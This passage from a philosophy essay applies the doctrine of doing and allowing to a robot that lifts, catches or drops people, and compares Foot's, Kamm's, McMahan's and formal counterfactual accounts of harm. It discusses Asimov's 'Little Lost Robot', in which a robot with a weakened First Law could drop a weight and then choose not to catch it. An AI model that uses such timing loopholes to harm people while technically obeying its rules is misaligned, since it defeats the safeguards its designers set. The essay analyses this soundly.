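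Another of her examples avoids the problem. Baxter is about to shoot Victor when Sassan shoots him first, and Victor dies at exactly the same time and from exactly the same kind of wounds as he would have if Baxter had shot him. Sassan still killed Victor, because Sassan started the sequence that led to his death. Likewise, the person from the flood died from the fall, which the robot started. If the robot had instead let them slip back into the water, they would have drowned, as they were about to when it found them, and on Foot's account the robot would only have allowed their death.

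### Letting oneself do harm

In the cases so far, the robot's last contribution was to open its grip. But suppose the robot has lifted someone from the floor and its battery is running down. It has time to lower them but doesn't, and when the power runs out, they fall. The robot's last contribution is a failure to prevent the fall, but the person is in danger only because the robot lifted them.

Philosophers call this letting oneself do harm. In Ingmar Persson's example, Spasm, a woman has her finger on the trigger of a gun and feels a spasm coming on. If she doesn't suppress it, the gun will go off and kill someone. In Jason Hanna's example, Poisoner, a woman has put poison in a teapot that a man drinks from every afternoon, and he will die unless she warns him. Hanna says that if she doesn't warn him, she fails to prevent her earlier behaviour from having been a killing, but the failure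 to warn is not itself a killing.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hanna argues that a poisoner's failure to warn her victim is morally equivalent neither to doing harm nor to merely allowing it. In one of Hanna's two comparisons, the poisoner can either warn her victim or save five strangers from drowning. Intuitively, she must warn her victim. But if failing to warn him were merely allowing harm, she should save the five, since we should normally save the greater number when we can't save everyone.

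Suppose five people are about to drink from the teapot, and she can reach them in time to warn them only by driving over an unconscious man on a narrow mountain path. Intuitively, she must not drive over him. But if failing to warn them were doing harm, she would be choosing between killing one person and killing five, and should kill the one.

So it seems to matter both whether a threat is one's own and whether one would be doing harm now or did it earlier. Persson is suspicious of both ideas. He finds it mysterious that the present should have special importance, and he sees "repulsive moral self-indulgence" in caring more about one's own violations of rights than about other people's.

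In *Letting Climate Change*, Unruh defends both intuitions. He classes letting oneself do harm as a kind of allowing harm, but adds that it can come with a special obligation to the victim. The woman who put poison in the teapot wronged the man who drinks from it, so she owes him more help than she owes a stranger. She should save him ahead of five drowning strangers, but the obligation is too weak to permit killing someone to reach him.

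Hanna had considered and rejected a similar explanation because it doesn't seem to cover harm that someone has yet to do. He imagines a person whose condition will make them sleepwalk violently unless they buy an expensive drug. They ought to buy it, even if giving the money away would prevent more harm, but they haven't wronged anybody yet. Unruh replies that we can also have obligations to people we can foresee wronging. Someone prone to drunk driving ought to book a cab before going out, even if the fare could have saved a life through a charity.

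Unruh also considers calling the failure to warn a doing, on the grounds that the poisoning and the silence make up one extended act. This would explain why the poisoner must put her victim ahead of the drowning strangers, but not why she must not run over the man on the path. Unruh does not favor a third category between doing and allowing either, which she calls "dallowing". Its defenders would still have to say how much easier dallowing is to justify than doing, and why.

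Unruh's explanation fits a poisoner better than a robot that carefully lifts a patient who has asked to be moved. The lift doesn't wrong the patient, so it is less clear where the robot's special obligation comes from. Unruh's partial answer is that even blameless agents may have to take responsibility for dangers they created. If someone poisons the tea because another person mislabelled the arsenic as sugar, it still seems she should hurry back to the teapot once she finds out. By the same reasoning, a robot that has lifted someone should put lowering them safely ahead of helping others, even if the lift was proper. An explicit or implied promise to lower them would support the same conclusion without relying on a past wrong.

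How the person came to be at a height matters when the robot can catch two falling people only with the arm that is holding someone else. In the Lifted case, arguing that the robot is only letting itself do harm by releasing the person would do little to defend it, because Hanna's drowning example suggests that one should save one's own victim before a larger number of strangers. In the Caught case, the robot didn't create the danger, so it has no such reason to put the person it is holding ahead of the two.

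In a robot version of Spasm, a fault in the gripper's wiring is about to open the fingers, and the controller detects the fault and could override it but does not. Persson thinks it can't matter morally whether a twitch comes from inside or outside the agent's body. If he is right, failing to override the fault is no worse than failing to stop a gust of wind from blowing the person off a ledge. Unruh reports that Woollard, in later work, holds that agents have a special responsibility for what their bodies do. This disagreement matters less in the Lifted case, because there the robot also lifted the person.

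### A weight the robot could catch again

Isaac Asimov's short story "Little Lost Robot" (1947) describes a similar problem. A research station uses robots whose makers have shortened their First Law. The law still forbids them to injure a human being, but no longer forbids them to let one come to harm through inaction. Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's chief robopsychologist, worries that such a robot could still kill. It could drop a weight above someone, knowing that it could catch the weight in time. Once the weight was falling, the robot could choose not to catch it, because the robot would play no further active part in the injury.

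The trick works by judging each moment separately. When the robot lets go of the weight, it expects to catch it, so letting go doesn't seem to be an injury. When it fails to catch the weight, it is only failing to act. But on Foot's account, an agent merely allows a sequence to continue only if the agent did not start it, and the robot started this one. Like the poisoner Hanna describes, the robot fails to prevent its earlier act from having been a killing when it doesn't catch the weight.

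The robot's plan when it let go also matters. If it was already programmed not to catch the weight, letting go was an ordinary killing, and its ability to catch the weight is irrelevant. Calvin's worry is more interesting if the robot was going to catch the weight and its plan changed during the fall. Letting go may then have been no worse than a reckless stunt, and most of the fault lies in failing to catch the weight. The robot still killed the person by dropping the weight, just as a poisoner kills by putting poison in a teapot, even if she had time to change her mind afterwards.

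In the same case with the person in place of the weight, the robot has lifted them 3 m and briefly opens its hands to improve its hold, expecting to close them again. If its hands can reach 1 m below the point of release, it has √(2 × 1 / 9.81) ≈ 0.45 s to catch the person, and the whole fall would take just under 0.8 s. For a human being, opening the hands and not closing them again in that time would be almost a single act. A controller that issued 1,000 commands a second would have about 450 chances to command the catch, so the release and the failure to catch could result from separate decisions.

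If the robot lets go of the person and doesn't catch them, it kills them by letting go, even though it could still have saved them by catching them within the first 0.45 s. Failing to catch them is not a second killing, but it may be a worse decision than letting go. Lifting them earlier wasn't a killing either, because the robot could have lowered them safely at any time before it let go.

The answer is different on Foot's account in the Caught case. The robot didn't start the original fall, so opening its hands enables that fall to continue, and failing to close them again is forbearing to prevent it. If the robot lets go soon after the catch, neither is a killing on her account, no matter how easily it could have held on.

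## Comparing the outcome with what would have happened otherwise

Foot sorts deaths by tracing the events that actually led to them. Counterfactual accounts instead compare how things went for the victim with how they would have gone in some other situation, called the baseline. An agent does harm if the victim ends up worse off than in the baseline. If the victim is no worse off, an agent who could have prevented the harm only allowed it. We can then classify what the robot does without deciding when a fall begins or whether gravity alone is a threat, but the answer depends on which baseline we choose.

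### A world without the robot

The simplest version compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never existed. Without the robot, the person in the Lifted case would be standing on the floor, so the robot did harm. The person in the Caught case would have fallen to their death anyway, so the robot only allowed the death. Foot's account leads to the same conclusions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a counterexample of Kagan's. A king's youngest son squanders his inheritance and begs for food from his elder brother, who is now king. The brother refuses, and the young man starves. If the elder brother had never existed, the younger one would have inherited the throne and would not have starved, so on this test the new king killed him. Yet he clearly only let him die. The test goes wrong because an agent's existence makes many differences unrelated to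 the conduct we are judging. Suppose a hospital removed the safety nets under its balconies when it bought the robot, and a visitor then falls from a balcony while the robot stands idle nearby. Without the robot there would have been a net, so on this test the robot killed the visitor, even though it never touched them.

A narrower baseline is what would have happened if the agent had existed but been somewhere else. If the new king had been abroad, his brother would still have starved, and if the robot had been away for repairs, the nets would still have been missing. Both agents now count as only allowing the death, which is the right verdict. The verdicts on the Lifted and Caught cases don't change.

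Howard-Snyder gives a counterexample to this version. Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death. If he had stayed home sick, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing in the same way at the same time. The victim is no worse off than if Franz had been absent, so on this test Franz merely allowed the death. But Franz obviously killed the victim, and Howard-Snyder adds that Hans's readiness to step in does not make what Franz did any less wrong.

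The same example works with two lifting robots that run the same faulty software. One picks up a patient, raises them 3 m and opens its grip. If that robot had been at its charging station, the other would have lifted the patient at the same moment and dropped them from the same height. The absence test therefore implies that the robot that dropped the patient only allowed them to die. A manufacturer could then make its robots' killings count as letting die by supplying a faulty spare with each robot.

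The test is also too lenient in the Caught case if the robot does more than let go, because the result depends on whether the person would have died anyway, not on what killed them. Suppose the robot catches someone who is falling to their death and then hurls them at the floor. By this test, it has only allowed their death, because they would have died without it. The test gives the same result for the robot that lifts a drowning person out of a flood and drops them onto rocks, although on Foot's account that robot does harm.

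The test also needs a time at which the robot's absence begins. If the robot had been absent all afternoon, the lifted person would be on the floor. If it had vanished a moment before the release, they would have been 3 m up with nothing to hold them, and would have died just as the caught person would. So an absence that begins at the last moment turns even the Lifted case into letting die. To avoid this, we have to start the absence before the lift, and the bare idea of absence doesn't tell us to do that. (Alan Donagan's related test leaves the agent in place but supposes that it cannot act.)

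### Why not compare with anything the robot could have done?

Comparing the release with the robot's other options, without considering absence, might seem simpler, but Kagan points out that it erases the distinction between doing and allowing harm. The robot would count as killing the person because they would have lived if it had held on. But someone who watches Maude drown when they could have saved her would also count as doing harm, because she would have lived if they had acted differently. The same holds for every ordinary case of allowing harm, because an agent can't allow what it couldn't have prevented. A robot that stood still while someone fell past its arms would count as having killed them, just as a robot that dropped them would.

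A useful baseline therefore has to leave out some of what the agent could have done. If a robot drops someone it caught, the fact that they would have died on an empty street may help to show that the robot let them die. It doesn't show that the robot is blameless, even though the robot would have had no responsibility for the death if it had been absent. Bennett thinks "only a muddle" could make the two situations seem alike. An absent agent has nothing to do with the death, while one that is present and could prevent it makes a choice, and the death is a consequence of that choice.

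### Taking back only one's own help

Another baseline removes the robot's support but leaves the rest of the world as it was. Frances Kamm's account of letting die depends on this kind of comparison. She holds that letting die has two essential properties that can make it more acceptable than killing: the victim loses only life they would have had with the agent's help at that time, and the agent would otherwise be interfered with. She argues that these properties matter because the victim has a stronger claim to what they have independently of the agent's current efforts than to what those efforts provide.

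In the Caught case, the person loses only the life that the robot's grip was providing. In the Lifted case, the person could survive without the robot until it picked them up, but by the time of the release they depend on its grip as completely as the caught person does. If "at that time" means the instant of the release, the lifted person also loses only what the robot was providing. Kamm's reason for the condition counts against this narrow reading. The person on the floor had a strong claim to a life that didn't depend on the robot, and it would be strange if the robot could weaken that claim by lifting them. We should therefore ask what they would have had if the robot had neither lifted nor held them.

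Kamm's other property fits a robot less well. Holding on imposes on a person whose arms ache, but a robot loses only some electricity and the use of an arm, and those losses may matter more to its owner or to other people who need the robot than to the robot itself. Kamm also accepts that some killings have both properties, and she regards these as morally equivalent to letting die. So even if dropping the caught person is a killing, it may need no more justification than letting them die would.

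Skow deals with life support by using Moore's "morally appropriate baseline", which has two conditions. The agent must only be returning the victim to the state they would have been in if nobody had provided the defence, such as the life-saving machines. It must also have been morally permissible to leave them in that state from the beginning.

The release in the Lifted case fails the first part of Moore's test, because without the robot's support the person would have been standing on the floor. The release in the Caught case passes the first part, because without the robot's grip the person would have kept falling. The second part depends on whether the robot was permitted not to catch them. It probably was if it could have caught them only by abandoning two other people, but probably not if it was a rescue robot with nothing else to do. A robot that was required to catch them can't excuse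 dropping them on the grounds that they would otherwise have fallen. Moore's test therefore supports calling the release in the Caught case letting die only if the robot was permitted to leave the person to fall.

Skow uses the baseline only to judge how hard a death is to justify. He doesn't use it to define killing, so Bennett's objection to putting a moral judgment into that definition would not apply. The moral judgment in the baseline also isn't circular, because it concerns never catching the person, and we can make it before deciding whether the robot may let go.

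Both tests also work well for a case between the two. Someone slips off a 1 m platform, and the robot catches them, raises them to 3 m and lets go. They were already falling, but without the robot they would have landed at about 4.4 m/s, probably with bruises, rather than at 7.7 m/s. The robot did more than withdraw its help or return them to where they would have been, so it is not excused under either test.

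### When the person has given up another handhold

Suppose a person hanging from a gutter lets go because the robot has taken hold of them. The baselines already give the right answer in this case, because without the robot the person would still be hanging there.

The case is harder if the person could reach a handhold only because the robot caught them. Suppose a person is falling past a gutter too fast to grab it, and the robot catches them beside it. They take hold of the gutter, which could support them until help comes. But the robot's grip feels secure, so they let go of the gutter, and the robot swings them clear and drops them. Without the robot they would have died, so the release only returns them to where they started. The case meets Moore's first condition, and it also meets Kamm's if we look only at what the person had before the robot arrived and at the moment of release.

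This seems wrong, because for a few seconds the person could have survived without the robot by hanging from the gutter. They gave up that hold because the robot was holding them, so the fair comparison is with hanging from the gutter, even though the robot had made that possible.

The baseline can't change just because the person expects the robot to hold on. Nearly everyone who is caught expects this as soon as they feel the grip close, so almost no release would count as letting die. We could ask instead whether the person would have survived if they had known from the moment of the catch that the robot was going to let go. The person beside the gutter would have held on to that, while a person in open air could have done nothing to save themselves.

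### A formal definition with a default

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) give a formal definition of harm that explicitly includes the choice of baseline. They wrote it with autonomous systems in mind, since these have no informal understanding of harm to guide them. The definition uses a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how they depend on one another. The variable O is the outcome, and a function u gives each outcome a utility from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The model also contains a default utility d.

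Suppose that the event X = x actually happens and that the actual outcome is o. The event harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- **H1:** u(o) < d.
- **H2:** For some alternative x′, the fact that X was x and not x′ causes the outcome to be o and not some o′ with a higher utility.

It *strictly* harms them if, in addition:

- **H3:** u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that would have followed if X had been x′.

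"Causes" has a technical meaning here. The event and the outcome must both actually occur. There must also be some set of variables, possibly empty, such that if we hold them at their actual values and change X to x′, the outcome changes to o′. The cause must have no unnecessary parts.

Let R = 1 mean that the robot lets go and R = 0 that it holds on. The person either lives, with utility 1, or dies, with utility 0. In both the Lifted and Caught cases, they die if R = 1 and live if R = 0, so letting go rather than holding on causes them to die rather than live. Both cases therefore satisfy H2 and H3. They also satisfy H1, the only remaining condition, if d is greater than 0.

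In a companion paper, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, also define an amount of harm. Relative to a given alternative, it is max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)), and the harm that an event causes is the largest such value over all the alternatives. With the utilities above, this simply equals d:

| Case | Default | d | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifted | Standing on the floor | 1 | 1 |
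| Caught | Continuing to fall | 0 | 0 |
| Caught | Being lowered safely | 1 | 1 |
| Caught, after letting go of the gutter | Hanging from the gutter with a strained shoulder | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The causal equation is the same in every row, so whether the robot did harm depends only on the default. The same is true in an example from Beckers and colleagues, in which a man decides not to give a friend a set of golf clubs. If the friend had no reason to expect the clubs, he isn't harmed. But if he is the man's caddy and has received new clubs every season for years, the default plausibly includes the clubs, so he is harmed. Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for choosing a default. They think it is an advantage of their account that people who disagree about harm can trace the disagreement to their choice of default.

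Their definition handles the faulty spare robot. If the robot holding the patient hadn't dropped them, the other would have, so the patient would have died either way. But the other robot didn't drop anyone. If we keep that fact fixed and suppose that the first robot doesn't let go, the patient lives. The release is therefore a cause of death, and with a default of 1 it harms the patient.

H3 matters when the alternative would have been worse. In the paper's main example, a self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead and steers into a safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob. If the only other option was to hit the stationary car, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob says the car could have alerted him and he would have steered clear. If we add that option to the model, the car strictly harmed him. Similarly, a robot that is about to topple over might drop a patient, breaking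 their leg, because holding on would crush them. The manufacturer and the patient could agree about the default and still disagree about whether the robot had time to lower the patient.

### What should the default be?

The obvious argument for a default of 0 in the Caught case is that the person was about to die. Similarly, when a rescuer breaks a woman's arm while pulling her out of a river, Beckers and colleagues find it defensible to set her default at drowning, in which case the rescuer hasn't harmed her. But they also describe a military drone that bombs refugees whom rebels were about to kill, and their intuition is that the drone harmed the refugees. That requires a default on which the refugees live, although they too were about to die.

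So an impending death can't always lower the default to 0. Perhaps it does so only when the person dies from the threat they were already facing, as in the Caught case but not in the drone case. This is plausible, but we would then have to ask, as Foot does, which sequence of events led to the death. We can't tell that from d alone, because d measures how badly off the person would have been, not what was threatening them.

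A default of 1 in the Caught case creates a different problem. On this definition, failing to act can be a cause, so a robot that could have caught a falling person and didn't would also harm them. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, the expanded journal version, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024) discuss a similar objection from Jonathan Richens and his co-authors, who define harm differently. A man keeps his golf clubs, not knowing that a thief will rob his friend unless the friend is holding one. If the default is that the friend isn't robbed, keeping the clubs harmed him, but Richens and his co-authors think it only failed to benefit him.

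Beckers and colleagues accept that he was harmed, but say that this doesn't make the man blameworthy. They use "harm" in a morally neutral sense in which forest fires also harm people. That is a reasonable answer, but a robot that lets someone die can also harm them in this sense. So saying that the robot harmed the person is not the same as saying that it did harm rather than allowing it.

Richens and his co-authors use a default action rather than a default utility, and in medical cases that action is giving no treatment. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild drug cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, while a strong drug cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way 80% survive, yet doctors prefer the mild drug. Compared with no treatment, the mild drug harms nobody, while the strong drug harms 10% of patients by killing people who would have recovered without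 it. Beckers and colleagues compare all the options and use being cured as the default. If the drugs' effects are independent, they calculate the harm as 16% for the mild drug and 20% for the strong one.

They reject "no treatment" as the default because a doctor who treated nobody would then count as harming nobody. The same objection applies to using "no catch" as the default for the robot, since a robot that never caught anyone would also count as harming nobody. This is a good objection to using the default in a general account of harm, but a weaker one if the question is who killed whom. A defender of the doctrine can agree that the idle doctor and the idle robot kill nobody, and still condemn them for letting people die.

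Other work on AI has used several different baselines. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* takes the absence of the software as its baseline, so the software harms an expert's prediction only if the expert would have been right without it.

Under the baseline in that 2024 paper, a robot that lets go could harm a person it lifted, who was safe without it, but not a person it caught. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) instead measures harm against a baseline decision with a harmless outcome. Holding on can serve as that baseline, but not catching the person can't, because it would have been fatal. Letting go then does harm in both cases. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) adopts the definition of harm that uses a default utility for use in safety specifications, and describes the default as the expected or "normal" utility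 in the situation. For someone in a robot's arms, that could be the normal result of falling off a roof or of being caught.

These choices have practical effects, as Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) argue about medical decisions in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, but nobody has settled how to make them. The expanded 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm* still leaves the factors that determine the default to further empirical and philosophical study. It suggests that a default can change over time, since a patient used to a medication may come to treat their present condition as normal. The default for a caught person might likewise rise gradually while the robot carries them, so there would be no need to find the exact moment when the original fall stopped mattering.

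*What it means for an event to harm* (2024) defends a historical baseline, but for the robot we still need to know how far back to look. Just before the release, the lifted person and the caught person are both alive in its grip, so both lose their lives when it lets go. An example from Kamm suggests that we shouldn't rely on losses of this kind. A driver is taking five healthy people to get anti-venom before a plague of snakes arrives, and can get there in time only by running over a healthy person in the road. All six stand to lose the health they now have, but it still seems impermissible to run over the one.

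Kamm holds that the right baseline is what would happen if the agent did not intervene, except where something else would have caused the same harm anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Colombo's objection that Kamm's confidence in this baseline depends on already accepting a particular account of doing and allowing. The objection has some force here, because "not intervening" could mean that the robot never catches the person, or that it keeps its grip closed after catching them.

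## Withdrawing a support that one provides oneself

To decide whether an agent let a person die, McMahan asks who was supplying the support that kept the person alive, and whether the supplier was still supplying it when it ended. He doesn't need a baseline like Kamm's. He thinks a rescuer who stops rescuing someone has only failed to save them, even if stopping took some effort.

### The firefighter and the enemy

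McMahan's main example is Burning Building. Someone jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter puts a self-standing net underneath. In one version, the jumper's enemy takes the net away while the firefighter's back is turned. In the other, the firefighter moves the net to another building to break the fall of two other people. According to *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, McMahan thinks the enemy kills the jumper and the firefighter lets the jumper die, although both remove the same net.

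His 1993 paper, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains such differences by three factors: whether the person who withdraws the aid also provided it, whether the aid is self-sustaining or needs more from that person, and whether it is already working. On this account, withdrawing aid is letting die if the person who withdraws it provided it and it is either not self-sustaining or not yet working. Otherwise, withdrawing it is killing.

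The enemy kills because he didn't provide the net. The firefighter did provide it, and it is not yet operative because the jumper has not landed in it. If the net had already caught the jumper and hung 10 m above the street, cutting it down would probably be killing, even if the firefighter did it, because the net would be holding the jumper without any more help.

McMahan also uses a version of Bennett's accountant story in which the money would save lives, which the encyclopedia calls Impoverished Village. A donor who telephones to stop the payment lets the villagers die, because the money is still the donor's and has not yet reached anyone. If the money had already paid for a well and the donor later had the well filled in, that would be killing, because by then the well would no longer depend on the donor.

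In Rickless's example Hospital, a doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator when five more patients arrive who will die without it. The doctor disconnects the first patient to save the five. On McMahan's account, the doctor lets the first patient die, because the respirator, though already working, was still using the hospital's resources.

In *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan (2002) restates the account more generally. An agent lets a person die, rather than killing them, if the person was already at some risk of dying whatever the agent did, the agent was not responsible for that risk, and the person died but could have survived if the agent had provided help or continued to provide it. In one of his examples, a swimmer tries to haul a drowning man to shore, but the man panics and claws at him, and the swimmer has to shove him off to avoid drowning too. McMahan thinks it would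 be absurd to call the swimmer a killer, since if he had never tried to save the man, he would clearly have let him die rather than killed him.

### Applying the three factors to the grip

In the Caught case, the robot didn't cause the fall, and its own grip keeps the person alive. So on McMahan's account, the robot lets the person die if it opens its grip.

McMahan says that aid can still be in progress when the provider has nothing more to do, as long as the person's survival depends on the provider's resources. He counts the provider's body, possessions, money and influence as resources. On this account, a locking grip is not self-sustaining even though it stays closed without power, because it still uses the robot's arm.

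McMahan also classes the robot's act as letting die whether or not it has already taken the person's weight. If the robot reaches out and draws its arm back before touching them, its aid is not yet operative, and if it lets go after holding them for a tenth of a second, its aid is not self-sustaining. On Skow's view, however, only the command to let go causes the death.

Timing matters if the support can keep working without the provider. Suppose a robot on a riverbank throws a rope to someone who is drowning. If it pulls the rope back before they grasp it, the rope was not yet helping them, and the robot lets them drown. If they have grasped the rope and the robot is holding the other end, letting go is still letting die. But if the robot has tied that end to a tree and the person can pull themselves out, cutting the rope kills them.

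In McMahan's example of self-sustaining aid, a worker seals a cracked pipe at a factory before any toxic chemicals escape. Years later he returns and removes the seal, and someone dies. The worker kills that person, because the seal had been protecting them without any further contribution from him. A robot with a detachable gripper could provide similar aid. Suppose it catches someone, locks the gripper around their harness and a railing, and drives away. If it later returns and unlocks the gripper, it seems to kill them.

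But the robot might come back because it needs the gripper to catch somebody else. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (Persson and Savulescu 2005) quotes a passage from McMahan's 1993 paper in which he says that keeping someone on a machine is continuing aid when it uses the provider's resources and "exacts opportunity costs from him". Leaving a gripper on a railing also has an opportunity cost, as would leaving the seal on the pipe if another pipe cracked and the worker had no other seal. If that cost is enough to make aid continuing, the worker who took the seal to mend the second pipe would only let someone die. If it is not enough, it is unclear why a locking grip should count as continuing aid when the robot has no other use for its arm. McMahan admits that the idea of providing aid is vague and leaves substantial grey areas.

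The Outsider case is clearer. The stranger with the stolen password did not provide the grip, so he kills the person by opening it. McMahan does allow that one person can withdraw aid on another's behalf. He imagines a woman whose kidneys are keeping a sick violinist alive. She wants to disconnect herself but can't reach the switch, so she asks a doctor to flip it. McMahan thinks it would be arbitrary to say that the doctor kills the violinist if the woman would only have let him die by flipping the switch herself. Similarly, a technician who opens the grip on the hospital's instructions acts for the provider, while the stranger does not, even if they send the motor the same command.

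| Case | Did the agent provide the support? | Is it self-sustaining? | Is it operative? | Result on McMahan's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot draws back before catching a falling person | Yes | No | No | Letting die |
| The robot opens its grip in the Caught case | Yes | No | Yes | Letting die |
| The robot unlocks a gripper it left on a railing | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably killing |
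| A stranger opens the robot's grip | No | No | Yes | Killing |

### When the agent created the need for help

The Lifted case doesn't meet McMahan's definition of letting die, because the robot is responsible for the person being at risk. McMahan compares such an agent with a guest at a party on a dock who accidentally bumps another guest, who can't swim, into the water. If the first guest doesn't rescue him, that failure is in itself only letting him die, but it turns the earlier bump into a killing.

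If we treat the robot the same way, opening its grip only ends its support, and the lift becomes the act that killed the person. The verdict that the robot killed them is right, but it seems odd to say that it did so by lifting them. The bump put the man in danger immediately, whereas a lift is harmless as long as the grip holds. If the robot drops a patient an hour after a careful lift, it is more natural to say that it killed them by dropping them.

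Another of McMahan's examples avoids this difficulty. Someone takes a fish out of an environment where it could live without help, puts it in a tank and then stops providing what it needs. McMahan says that this conduct, taken as a whole, is more than letting the fish die. Likewise, we can say that the robot killed the person by lifting and then dropping them, without deciding which act was the killing.

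The account also has difficulty when one robot lifts a patient and passes them to a second robot, which drops them. The second robot provided the support that ended but didn't lift the patient off the floor, so the account seems to imply, wrongly, that it only let the patient die and that the first robot killed them by lifting them carefully. McMahan could answer by extending his remarks about doctors who work in shifts. If one doctor connects a patient to a machine and the next doctor in charge disconnects them, McMahan treats the second doctor as continuing the work of the first. If both robots are carrying out a lift for the same hospital, they can similarly count as one provider that took the patient off the floor and then dropped them.

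An agent who causes someone's need for help does not always have a special reason to provide it. In another of McMahan's examples, a doctor saves an unconscious cellist with the only available drug, knowing that in ten years it will give him a kidney disease. He will then survive only if he is connected to her body. McMahan thinks she has no special reason to agree, because the drug has been good for the cellist even if she refuses. But if another drug would have cured him without this side effect, she does have a special reason, because he is worse off than he would have been if she had acted as she ought to have.

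Catching a falling person is usually like the case with only one drug. It makes them depend on the robot's grip, but it leaves them no worse off, even if the robot soon lets go. If the robot could just as easily have guided them into a safety net, catching them is like choosing the worse drug. The robot then has a special reason to keep holding them, although it didn't cause their fall.

McMahan also says that someone who takes back a life-support machine lets its user die only if the user did not lose access to other support by using it. This qualification applies to a person who lets go of a gutter because the robot has taken hold of them.

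### Does "one's own resources" contain a moral judgment?

Persson and Savulescu share McMahan's aim of defining killing and letting die without moral terms, but they think he fails. He says aid is still in progress when it uses resources that "properly belong" to the provider. They take this to mean resources the provider may rightfully use, so they suspect him of classing some withdrawals as letting die because those withdrawals are permissible. McMahan criticises a similar mistake in people who say a mother who doesn't feed her baby kills it. He thinks she lets it die, and that people call her conduct killing because they want to condemn it strongly.

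McMahan's partial reply is that owning something doesn't always make it permissible to take it away. In an example from *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a man removes his own net from beneath someone jumping to escape a fire, because the fire might damage the net's expensive frame. On McMahan's test he lets the jumper die, but his action is plainly wrong, and many people would call it murder. So "letting die" on this test isn't just another name for permissible withdrawal.

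But "properly belong" is still a moral or at least a legal idea, and McMahan wanted empirical criteria. He could ask only who put the support in place, not who owned it. Then someone who stole the jumper's own net, put it under him and took it away again would count as merely letting him die. If that seems wrong, it is hard to keep ownership out of the test.

Persson and Savulescu also object that McMahan classifies the same removal differently depending on who performs it. They think there is "a solid sense" in which a provider and an outsider who remove the same aid do the same thing. The hospital's technician and the stranger with the password may send the same command to the robot's motor, and the person falls in the same way.

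This objection is weaker in the robot's case than in the firefighter's. Only the person holding a door open can stop holding it, while anyone else has to make them stop. This difference doesn't depend on who owns the door or who has a right to do what. The robot can likewise stop holding someone, while a stranger can only make it stop. A firefighter who has put up a self-standing net and gone to work elsewhere isn't holding anything, so McMahan needs some other fact, such as who provided the net, to distinguish him from the enemy. But the difference between stopping and making someone else stop doesn't show that stopping is letting die.

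Persson and Savulescu instead define letting something happen as leaving things as they are. You let an event happen if it will happen unless something changes, you know you could make a change that would prevent it, you decide not to make any such change, and the event happens because of that decision. On this definition, the mother lets her baby die. But a person in the robot's grip won't fall unless something changes. If the robot opens its grip, it causes that change, so it doesn't let the person fall.

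They support this with an example about one's own death, because they think few people see a moral difference there between killing and letting die that could distort how they describe the case. Someone is keeping warm in a shelter during a blizzard by feeding a fire. If they walk out and freeze, they have caused their own death. If they stay inside and stop feeding the fire, they have let themselves die. A command to open the grip resembles walking out of the shelter, while failing to recharge the battery of a powered grip resembles failing to feed the fire. McMahan rejects this contrast for life support. He says that if I have been keeping someone alive with my machine, I let them die whether I disconnect them or fail to recharge the machine's battery.

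The blizzard example makes it sound odd to say that someone who walks out into the snow lets themselves die. But nobody in the example is aiding anyone else, so McMahan could deny that it bears much on ending a rescue. The case of the swimmer who shoves off the drowning man is a fairer test. Persson and Savulescu don't find it absurd to say that the swimmer causes the man's death, because they think it can be permissible to cause a death, or even to kill. Their answer is consistent, but it gives up a description of the swimmer that many people find natural.

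They also object that, on McMahan's account, a provider who withdraws the aid lets the person die and one who leaves it in place lets the person live, so the provider lets something happen either way. McMahan could reply that continuing to hold someone is keeping them alive rather than letting them live. This sounds right for a grip held closed by a motor that must keep running, but less so for a locking grip, where the robot only has to leave things as they are.

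Persson and Savulescu think an agent who causes a death kills only by producing what we would single out as the cause of death, so not every release is a killing. If someone withdraws life support and the patient dies of the original disease, the disease kills the patient. But if the patient's body has adapted so completely to a drug that stopping it causes a fatal shock, whoever withdraws the drug has produced a new cause of death and has killed the patient.

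Their distinction gives different results in the Lifted and Caught cases. In the Lifted case, the robot produces the fall that kills the person, so it kills them. In the Caught case, the robot causes the death, but we may be able to say that the original fall from the roof kills the person. The robot would then neither kill them nor let them die. This depends on whether the fall after the release is the original fall or a new one. Persson and Savulescu admit that the idea of "the cause of death" is fuzzy, but they don't think anything of moral importance depends on it.

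Persson and Savulescu find a further oddity in McMahan's view when the outsider is also responsible for the original danger. If the stranger who opens the grip had earlier pushed the person off the roof, he would seem to kill them twice, first by pushing them and then by opening the grip, and they think this counts one killing too many. McMahan could reply that there was one killing, which the stranger began with the push and completed by opening the grip.

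One of their counterexamples is a man who removes all the fish from his aquarium, where he bred every fish except one that slipped in from the sea. On McMahan's view, they say, he kills that one but lets the others die. Similarly, if a robot held a person it had caught in one arm and a person it had lifted in the other, and opened both grips at once, it would let the first die and kill the second. But this result doesn't seem absurd, because the robot had saved the first from a fall and had taken the second from a safe floor.

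The two sides disagree less about what we may do. Persson and Savulescu reject the view that killing is harder to justify than letting die. They hold that if it was permissible never to provide some aid, it can also be permissible to withdraw it. McMahan hopes his account will help defend the moral relevance of the distinction, but he warns in the abstract of his 1993 paper that the intuitions behind it may turn out to be less well grounded than one could wish. In the paper, he considers a choice between killing one person to save two and letting the two die. He doubts that how one acts on a single occasion could matter more than the whole extra life that would be lost.

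The robot faces the same choice if it can catch two falling people only with the arm that is already holding someone. In the Caught case, McMahan's classification supports letting go, as it supports moving the net in the firefighter case. In the Lifted case, it counts against letting go, but his doubt makes it less clear that the classification should be decisive.

### The feeding tube in the Bland case

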